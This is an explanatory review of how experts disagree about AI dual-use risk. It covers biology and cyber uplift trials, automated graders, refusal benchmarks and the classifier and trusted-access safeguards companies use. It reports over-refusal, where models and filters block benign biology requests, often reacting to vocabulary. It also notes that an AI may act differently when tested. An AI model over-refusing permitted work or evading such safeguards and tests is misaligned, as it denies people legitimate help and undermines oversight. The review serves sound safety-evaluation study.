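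Shared criteria can raise agreement greatly. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with attacks on websites, kappa between pairs of raters rose from 0.22–0.41 to 0.93–0.97 after they calibrated their scoring. Before calibration, they agreed fairly well on sensitivity but poorly on accuracy and completeness, which sound more objective. When a fourth expert checked the scores, the ICC was 0.85 on the main data set but only 0.59 on a second one. Calibration may therefore have taught the raters to score alike without giving them a standard that others would apply the same way.

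Agreed labels can also hide how much the experts first differed. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts reviewed 300 requests separately and then settled on 150 through discussion, because the right label often depended on missing details such as whether the user had authorisation. Marshall and colleagues required consensus on their biology requests, which also hides any early disagreement.

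Experts can disagree even about whether an AI's work is good. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated the quality of a small number of AI-written biomedical analyses, and the ICC was −0.15. A likely reason is that the analyses were similar in quality, as in the invented example without answer A. Even so, the experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of analysis the study compared.

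### Facts, values and thresholds

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as how likely an attack is to succeed. Others are about values, including what counts as harm and how much risk a scientific benefit is worth. People can also agree on both and still draw the line in different places. Suppose two reviewers both think a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. If one accepts risks up to 1 in 10,000 and the other only up to 1 in a million, they will disagree about whether to stop it, and better evidence for that estimate won't settle it.

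A rating from 1 to 5 merges all of this into one number. Greene and colleagues therefore suggest that review forms require reviewers to describe the specific harm they fear and how it would happen. For example, the students' and experts' psilocybin ratings may have differed because only the students counted illegal drug production as a dual-use risk. If so, one sentence in the instructions could have removed much of the gap.

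Differences in values are harder to remove. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes a mental health case in which three experts rated AI replies with an overall ICC of only 0.27. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and reliability was lowest for how replies handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The disagreement was systematic because the experts held different views about what an AI should do for someone in distress. More training in a common scoring scheme might have made their scores match, but only by having some of them apply a standard they rejected.

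Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) argue in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that a test of when models should refuse biology requests has "no single correct answer", since the acceptable level of dual-use risk depends on human values and institutional rules. A public chatbot and a service for verified scientists should have different standards. Some apparent disagreement between experts may therefore disappear once they know which service they are judging for.

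### What could reduce the disagreement

Greene and colleagues propose addressing factual disagreements by giving reviewers the same background information, such as how often similar projects succeed, how many people have the relevant skills and what each safety measure costs. They also recommend that panel members think privately, then share their initial views in full before any discussion, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't sway the rest.

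Better procedures may bring only modest gains. The students in the study rated each project before and after answering the questions from the government guidance, and their average ratings hardly changed. Discussion can also produce agreement without making anyone more accurate. Greene and colleagues warn of group polarisation, in which people who already agree become surer of their view by talking to one another. The H5N1 board remained split after far more information and discussion than any reviewer of AI answers is likely to get.

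Thresholds are easier to align, at least in principle, because an institution can set one. Greene and colleagues give the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which picks a level of risk so low that almost everyone would accept it, then requires whatever measures are needed to reach it. They concede that this is much harder for biology, because a nuclear accident is fairly contained, while misuse of research could happen anywhere, after any delay, and may depend on an intelligent attacker's choices. Two reviewers with the same official threshold could still reach opposite decisions if their risk estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

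Reviewers could also stop debating points on which they already agree. More than 80% of reviews of the psilocybin project recommended stronger security, so Greene and colleagues suggest making that the default for research on psychoactive compounds. They say less experienced reviewers might be able to do simple sorting, but think it premature to dismiss the experts without more research.

Their remaining proposal is to make safer methods easier to adopt, so that a panel can choose them without agreeing on how large the risk is. The H5N1 board wanted something similar for publication. Its majority and minority both called for a way to share sensitive findings only with people who had a legitimate need for them, which would have given the board an alternative to publishing the details or withholding them from everyone.

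## Can experiments settle what experts dispute?

Some of the experts' disputes are about facts, such as whether a language model helps a beginner produce a virus, and experiments can sometimes settle those. But nobody may run the most direct experiment, which would be to give a model to people who want to start an epidemic and measure how often they succeed.

Researchers use tests that are safer but less direct than real misuse, listed here roughly from least to most direct. In knowledge tests, a model answers exam questions. In troubleshooting tests, the model has to work out why an experiment failed. Computer-based tasks call for finished work, such as a DNA design or a program. In laboratory trials, people work at a bench with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous organism. Each kind of test usually costs more than the one before it but leaves less to guess about what an attacker could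 do.

### Questions and computer tasks

Models do very well on knowledge tests. On the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% against an expert baseline of 60%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). But *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) finds that many of the test's questions resemble a science quiz more than practical work.

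The Virology Capabilities Test is much harder. Fifty-seven virologists helped develop it, and its 322 questions cover problems from real laboratory work. Many include images, and search engines are little help. In the usual format, each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. A random guess therefore has between a 1 in 16 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. AI Frontiers reports that in April 2025, GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts and o3 did better than 95%.

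Developers have released much stronger models since then. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology test questions no longer provide new information about models, and that recent gains are mostly on the difficult questions.

The experts' average may be low because the questions are very hard or because specialists disagree with some of the official answers. The average alone can't show which. Models that outscore most specialists are also harder for specialists to check.

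Ho and Berg point out that a model that fails such tests probably adds little risk, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. In one widely used test, for example, the model has to find errors that the test's makers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Even so, by Ho and Berg's count, question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations in mid-2025, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

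Computer-based tasks are closer to real work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents write code for laboratory robots and design DNA fragments for assembly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave some of these tasks, along with seven other sets of tasks, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Participants worked either with several leading models of the time or with the internet alone, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

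Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. This figure is a ratio of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which exceeds the ratio of the success rates themselves. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or between three and four times. The gain varied greatly by task:

| Task set | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
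| Designing DNA fragments (ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Experts without AI averaged 22.2% on the first test and 31.0% on the second, so beginners with AI beat them on both. Experts beat the beginners on a molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%, but the best model working alone scored 49.2%, so the beginners were evidently not getting all the help the models could give. People with AI were also overconfident, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident.

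The last row is probably an exception because the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that documents the method for that task, so participants no longer needed help finding it. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

### At the laboratory bench

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that model how someone would make a virus from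 its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. Participants received training in safety and using language models, but none in biology.

The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The trial needed specialists to choose good tasks, but instruments and DNA sequencing determined whether a sample passed, so the results didn't depend on the specialists' opinions.

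The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Some narrower results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that met that standard. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks.

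With this many comparisons, some will look favourable by luck. The planned comparisons also had little power to detect a real effect, because few people completed the harder tasks. For a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

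The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 people against 31. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, but Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that size. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that AI didn't help.

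*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 completed the three-day task, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance alone would favour the AI group by at least this much about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the five people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two.

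Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy for people without AI, though experts had helped participants who got stuck. They recommend that a stand-in task be safe, resemble something a plausible attacker would do, and be hard enough that almost nobody succeeds without AI. They also recommend splitting it into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and measuring results in a way that doesn't depend on an observer's opinion. Hong and colleagues' tasks were hard enough, but they were nearly as hard for people with AI. A useful task must be one that people with AI can sometimes finish, and researchers may not know which tasks those are until they have run the trial.

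Romero-Severson and colleagues propose recording in detail how people use the AI instead of aiming for statistical significance. Such records could show how a model helps or misleads people. In an early version of the pilot, for example, ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. But a few detailed cases are unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that AI helps on average.

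### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues found a large gain from AI and Hong and colleagues found little, although both used models of about the same age. Much of the difference probably comes from what they measured, since Zhang and colleagues scored answers and designs, while Hong and colleagues required working samples. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells better than text can. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also finds mixed evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks and describes hands-on skill as a significant barrier for non-experts.

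Beginners may also be unable to recognise bad advice. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. A specialist might have noticed the mistakes. A wrong answer that would only lower a model's score on a written test can set a beginner back by days in a laboratory. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

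The conclusion also depends on which outcome is chosen. Someone asking whether beginners can already do the work will look at how many completed it, but someone worried about attackers with months to spend may care more about how far people got. The AI group did better by that second measure. Defining success also takes judgement. After the trial ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for virus production to a fifth of its original level for practical reasons.

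Finally, results go out of date. Both studies used models from 2025, and research on hacking shows how much can change within months.

### A trial with a clear measure of success

In cybersecurity, researchers can test whether an attack works by trying it on a practice system. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues did this at the research organisation RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, about half of them working with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, attempted three chains of hacking challenges.

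The results were still inconclusive. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among beginners and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but the effects on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. So a trial with a clear measure of success can still be uninformative. AI helped beginners most with the first questions in a chain, which suggests it may mainly help people get started.

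Safeguards also affected what the trial measured. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Turning safeguards off brings a trial closer to measuring what a model could do, rather than the help a public product gives.

The same team later gave the challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. The earlier result may still fairly describe people using 2025 chatbots, but it was already a poor guide to the risk when RAND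 published it, four weeks before the newer one. Neither study included active defenders, so they don't show that a beginner could break into a well-guarded network.

Biology may change more slowly, because a computer program can't handle cells by itself, though laboratory automation is weakening that barrier.

### Can a model replace the specialist grader?

Large trials take too long to repeat for every new model. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink call uplift trials the gold standard in *Long-Form Tasks*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, but say they are too slow and expensive to use at scale. A cheaper method is to ask a model for laboratory instructions and have specialists grade them. Specialists are expensive too, so some researchers have another model grade the instructions.

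In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested an automatic grader at RAND that used rubrics to score 11 language models. The grader reached "parity" with human experts in preliminary checks, but the researchers said only a more rigorous study could establish how accurate it was.

The evidence for replacing specialists is thinner than "parity" might suggest. A follow-up paper, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), describes the earlier work's expert-graded set as 48 answers, all from the small model Mistral-7B. Three biologists with doctorates graded the answers, and Dev and colleagues treated the average grade as the correct one. Stronger models may make subtler mistakes, and a grader that does well on this set could still miss them.

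Dev and colleagues compared five ways of grading with a model on four sets of tasks, including these 48 answers. The simplest method, which puts the whole rubric in a single prompt, worked best. It reduced the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale, compared with simpler or older automatic graders. It also matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. For biology, the non-experts were three research assistants who had taken at most introductory college courses, so matching them is a much lower standard than matching a virologist. Dev and colleagues advise checking automatic graders against specialists before using them.

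Pencharz and colleagues found a large discrepancy when specialists checked an automatic grader's scores. One of their tasks asked for instructions for genetically modifying a petunia. A model graded each answer ten times, and the median counted as the answer's score. Specialists then reviewed a small sample of the answers that the grader had scored as workable, and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. The main reason was that the grader had been too lenient in applying the rubric's requirement to name the exact piece of DNA used to carry the new gene. Because the specialists reviewed only answers that had passed, they could not detect any that the grader had wrongly failed.

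Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested automatic checkers without using experts. Mahato edited answers by adding content, removing content or changing only the format, then examined whether the checkers' scores changed as they should. Across 7,200 judgements, none of the checkers met the standards Mahato had set in advance. They did better in a later experiment that asked about one criterion at a time and used ordered categories instead of continuous scores. This is compatible with RAND's result, because Mahato's checkers judged what information remained in an answer, while RAND's grader compared answers with an expert's rubric.

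A model can do some of a specialist's work by grading answers against a rubric, in which someone with the relevant knowledge has already written down what a good answer contains. Pencharz and colleagues say that their grader could not check facts, and would wrongly mark down a valid method that the rubric omitted. Little of their work on improving one rubric helped with the next task. Automatic grading can therefore apply a specialist's judgement to thousands of answers, but only for questions a specialist has already worked through.

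### Experiments that nobody may run

A member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team described a general form of this problem, tasks that are "unsafe to verify", in a note to colleagues titled *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. People often learn by trying something, observing the outcome and adjusting, but the most direct way to observe the outcome may also be the most dangerous. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but they may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not hold for patients.

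Developers who want an AI to make money can train it to increase the value of a pretend investment account, then a real one, and then a whole company. Each test is more direct and riskier than the last, but developers can learn from failure even in the riskiest. Alignment research may have no such range of tests. Developers could not correct the training of a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) after its release caused a catastrophe. The obvious substitute, rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators, also rewards the mistakes they miss. According to the note, AI might therefore speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, even if alignment is solvable in principle.

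How serious this problem is depends partly on how much we can learn about superhuman models from experiments with today's models, and partly on how gradually AI improves. If each model differs only slightly from the one before, tests on the older model are reasonable evidence about the newer one, but they might not be after a sudden jump in ability.

Biology has a similar problem. Nobody may run a trial with a pandemic pathogen, so researchers have to extrapolate from trials with harmless stand-ins. Ho and Berg doubt that even laboratory trials can fully settle the question. A trial may overstate the danger if the task is too simple, or if it provides a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. It may understate the danger because real attackers could have more time and determination.

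But virologists have long experience with both harmless and dangerous viruses, so they can at least say which steps would be harder with the real pathogen and which would be much the same. Researchers can then test some of the missing steps separately, for example by making participants work with fewer materials. Nobody has experience with a superintelligence. The closest available stand-in is a weaker model, and whether it is similar enough is one of the main disputes. Unlike a virus, an AI system may also behave differently when someone is testing it.

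Experience does not guarantee good judgement, even in biology. Before Hong and colleagues' results were known, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high. The researchers had also expected beginners to find growing cells difficult, yet more than half of those without AI managed it. A harmless trial exposed these mistakes, but if experts are equally wrong about a superintelligence, there may be no safe way to find out by experiment.

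## How do AI companies decide these requests, and what does that work build?

Companies can't wait for better experiments, because people ask AI models about viruses and software flaws every day. No team of specialists could read every request before the model answers it, so companies ask specialists to help write rules in advance. A classifier, a smaller model that sorts requests or answers into allowed and restricted, then applies the rules to each conversation.

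Anthropic has described much of how it decides these requests for one model, Claude Fable 5. It released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with restrictions on cybersecurity and biology questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It also offered approved users the same model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5.

### From expert advice to an automatic filter

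Someone first has to decide which knowledge to restrict. Wybitul suggests that experts estimate how often people use each component of a dangerous activity for harmless and harmful purposes, then give it a risk level. Anthropic writes its decisions into what it calls a constitution, a set of rules that separates restricted from allowed content.

The classifier learns the rules from examples, and AI systems can produce many of them. SC Media reports that Anthropic trained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers on conversations that broke its rules and on attacks generated by "internal automated red-teamers", which look for weaknesses in the safeguards. An expert who helps word one rule can therefore influence a huge number of later decisions, but a mistake in that rule can affect just as many.

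When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch and later Opus 5. With this fallback, as Anthropic calls it, a false positive (a harmless request that the classifier blocks) does less harm, because the user usually still gets an answer. A few cases go to investigators, who can examine the account as well as the text. Verified users can apply for wider access.

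### Fable 5's biology block

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it explains that its tests had shown the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Such a broad block requires little judgement about individual requests, because it depends only on whether a question looks like biology.

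Average figures can hide how much fallbacks affect virologists. The Hacker News (2026) reported that fallbacks of all kinds affected fewer than 5% of sessions. But Wybitul (2025) estimated that only 0.85% of queries were about pathogens, so a company could send every virologist to a weaker model and hardly change its overall numbers. The affected users did notice. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* mentions harmless requests that set off the safeguards and sessions that stopped in the middle of a task.

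Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, and gives clinicians more help. It still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't yet rely on it for research or drug development. Anthropic also keeps a "safety margin" by having the classifier block some requests that are very likely harmless but resemble restricted ones.

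If the mix of questions stayed about the same, most of what the first classifier blocked were questions that Anthropic later considered safe to answer. The 85% figure doesn't show whether more dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use content.

Many of the newly allowed questions were also easy to judge. A nurse could have told Anthropic that a question about a blood test is harmless. Describing such questions precisely enough for a small model to recognise them takes skill, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate how much an answer about virology would help an attacker, and Anthropic left virology requests blocked.

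### Finding software flaws but not exploiting them

Anthropic's cybersecurity rules draw finer distinctions. In a detailed list that it published for comment, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
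| Low-risk dual use | Examining publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, security training | Allow |

Defenders regularly use some of the techniques that Anthropic prohibits. It prohibits them because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do, or because the potential harm is so great. Specialists must make that comparison, but they can make it once for a whole type of activity. For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says that whether the work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation, which a classifier can't detect, so the rule is to block these requests.

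A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Anthropic originally wanted Fable 5 to find only vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find. This was a direct attempt to limit uplift, with those models as the baseline. But to apply this standard exactly, a classifier would have to determine whether other models could find a flaw that nobody has found yet.

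According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out in September, every user can now use the model to search source code for vulnerabilities, but exploit development remains restricted. A classifier can probably distinguish these two activities more easily than it can estimate how hard a flaw is to find, though this may not be why Anthropic changed the rule. The company had already argued that finding and reporting flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin that still blocks some harmless work, but it reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch.

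### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also relies increasingly on deciding who may use a model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, the model can find unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person directing each step. Before the release, OpenAI said it would first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, then extend it to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

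OpenAI has a similar arrangement in biology for selected institutions, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The company considers an applicant's governance, biosafety and security controls, and concedes that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers. OpenAI says a separate programme, Rosalind Biodefense, gives vetted developers and government partners access for work on biological defences.

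GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences, takes this approach furthest. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The company's main safeguard is trusted access, which gives verified users capabilities withheld from the public. OpenAI therefore makes most of the decision before the user asks anything.

Google seems to have moved towards separate filters. Marshall and colleagues report that Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical threshold for weapons risks but took precautions anyway. When they tested the model on the BioTIER requests in May 2026, it declined 45.5% of the risky ones, and none of the refusals came from a separate filter. By 2 July the same model declined 73.5%, and almost all the refusals came from a filter. The share of harmless questions it answered hardly changed. Google evidently improved its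 results without releasing a new model, although the test can't show how much harmful help the filter prevented.

### A thousand false alarms for each true case

Most people who ask about dangerous subjects mean no harm, so even an accurate classifier will usually be wrong when it blocks a request. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches every malicious request but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 requests, it will block the malicious one and about 1,000 harmless ones, so a blocked request has only about a 0.1% chance of being malicious.

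In general,

*false alarms per true case = (1 − π) × FPR / (π × TPR)*

where π is the share of requests that are malicious, FPR is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks (the false-positive rate) and TPR is the share of malicious requests that it catches (the true-positive rate). If the classifier catches only 90% of malicious requests, there are about 1,100 false alarms per true case. Wybitul cites a false-positive rate of around 0.5% for an earlier Anthropic system, which would give about 500. For one false alarm per true case, the rate would have to fall to 0.001%.

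Human experts could not simply sort through the rest. At ten minutes per request, 1,000 false alarms would take a specialist about four weeks. If the specialist wrongly suspected 5% of these harmless requests, 50 innocent users would still be under suspicion for each malicious one. The error rate may be higher, because qualified experts often disagree about borderline cases.

A second check helps most if it uses different information. If it also had a 1% false-positive rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first classifier's, it would reduce 1,000 false alarms to 10. A person reading the same text would probably misjudge many of the same requests, so investigators have good reason to look at information the classifier doesn't have, such as whether an account uses a false identity. The chance that both checks make the same mistake is also a reason to respond to most alarms with a fallback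 instead of a ban.

### What refusal benchmarks score

Refusal benchmarks test how well safeguards separate requests that a model should refuse from those it should answer. BioTIER contains 398 requests that a model should refuse from ordinary users and 144 that it should answer. For most responses, three AI graders vote on whether the model provided the substance of what the user wanted. They don't assess whether the information is correct, so a model fails whether its answer is a working method or only sounds dangerous. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of refusal policy, not of uplift.

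The 52 models tested refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the risky requests. The strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 76.3% of the harmless requests, while most models answered over 98%. Only 10 of the 398 risky requests were refused by every model at least seven times out of ten. The least restrictive model alone answered 95% of the risky requests, so one company's careful decisions may achieve little if a competitor's equally capable model answers the requests it refuses.

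BioTIER's consensus rule probably leaves out the most disputed cases, because a request that still divided the reviewers after three rounds could not enter the test in that form. The test does include requests close to the boundary. Ten of the 24 harmless themes cover subjects such as virology, biosafety and bioweapons, and two of the strictest models made most of their mistakes on harmless requests in those themes. But the reviewers agreed on how to classify even these requests, so a high score shows that a model agrees with experts mainly where the experts agree with one another. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds involve subjective judgement and that edge cases may remain.

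SecureBio (2026), in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, used the test to follow Claude Opus 5.5, which has safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's. On 29 October, even after the August rewrite, the model answered only 37.3% of the 144 harmless requests. A week later it answered 56.7% and still refused about 99% of the risky ones. This is better evidence of improvement than a fall in fallbacks alone, because SecureBio measured both kinds of mistake. The improvement again came on requests that experts had agreed were harmless.

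Weidener and colleagues avoided the need for experts to agree by using official lists to label requests. Their test, RefusalBench, has 47 sets of three requests. The requests in each set ask for the same protein-design task but with different target proteins. A request is "benign" if the target is a human protein with no biosecurity warning. It is "borderline" if the protein comes from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. It is "dual-use" if the protein comes from an organism under the strictest US controls or containment level, or if a protein database marks the protein as a toxin.

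Anyone can apply these rules and get the same labels, but the rules ignore what the user wants to do with the target. One dual-use request asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might be a weapon component or an antidote. In BioSecBench-Refusal, Wintermute and colleagues label a similar task, designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as routine because it resembles antivenom research. A model that refuses both requests looks too strict on BioSecBench-Refusal but well calibrated on the test that uses these rules.

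Weidener and colleagues summarise each model's performance with Youden's J:

*J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused*

A model that refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. These are some of the results from May 2026:

| Model | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
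| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 32.9% | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused the most requests, but it refused benign and dual-use requests at nearly the same rate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign requests as Opus 4.5 and could not improve on the dual-use ones, because Opus 4.5 already refused them all. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of good judgement.

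J depends just as much on the labels. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that explicitly aimed at harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused them 96% of the time, and its J rises from 0.132 to 0.922 when these requests replace the dual-use ones. Someone who thinks a model should help with antidotes might see Gemini's low score in the table as the result of a sensible policy. Weidener and colleagues say independent experts would have to judge whether refusals of borderline requests were warranted.

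J also gives equal weight to a percentage point of malicious requests answered and a percentage point of harmless requests refused. If one request in 100,000 is malicious, equal weighting is appropriate only if answering a malicious request is about 100,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The ratio might be higher for a question that could contribute to a pandemic and much lower for one about a minor poison. Choosing the ratio is a value judgement, so a company can't get it from a benchmark.

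Wintermute and colleagues tested whether safeguards respond to danger or only to vocabulary. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks whose hazard becomes clear only after some analysis. The researchers tried 16 combinations of models and agent software, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, which would give them a negative J. With GPT-5.5, for example, the company's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%.

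Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters mostly react to words associated with biological risk. When they asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. The improvement is small, and so is the sample, because the filters stopped many requests before the models could judge them. Still, this is some of the only evidence in these benchmarks about how well models judge the biology itself.

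### Five biology cases

Companies also learn from real use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biology cases that worried the company's investigators. In all five, working scientists used Claude, directly or through an intermediary, from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the work was planned for a military institute. In the second, a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on stronger models restricted this work to two weaker models, and Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

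The classifiers let the other three cases through. In one, Opus 5 drafted a grant application in about an hour for research on weakening a poxvirus. In the other two, scientists were designing venom molecules and toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic says the classifier was working as designed in those two cases, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these scientists were working on new compounds.

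Anthropic could not establish what the scientists intended and does not claim they meant harm. They may not have known the full purpose of their work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of employees believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Anthropic concluded that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in highly technical dual-use areas, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities. The cases support the first claim better than the second, because they show that a classifier alone can miss important context but don't test whether trusted access would have worked. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and outsiders can't examine the conversations. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it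 found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A credential check might have let some of these people in, because they were real scientists and the bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. To exclude them, an access programme would have to decide which countries and institutions to trust. It would also do little about an honest scientist whose employer has a hidden aim. Marshall and colleagues add that users could share their credentials, that oversight varies between institutions, and that verifying someone's identity does not verify their intent.

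### Where the difficult judgement went

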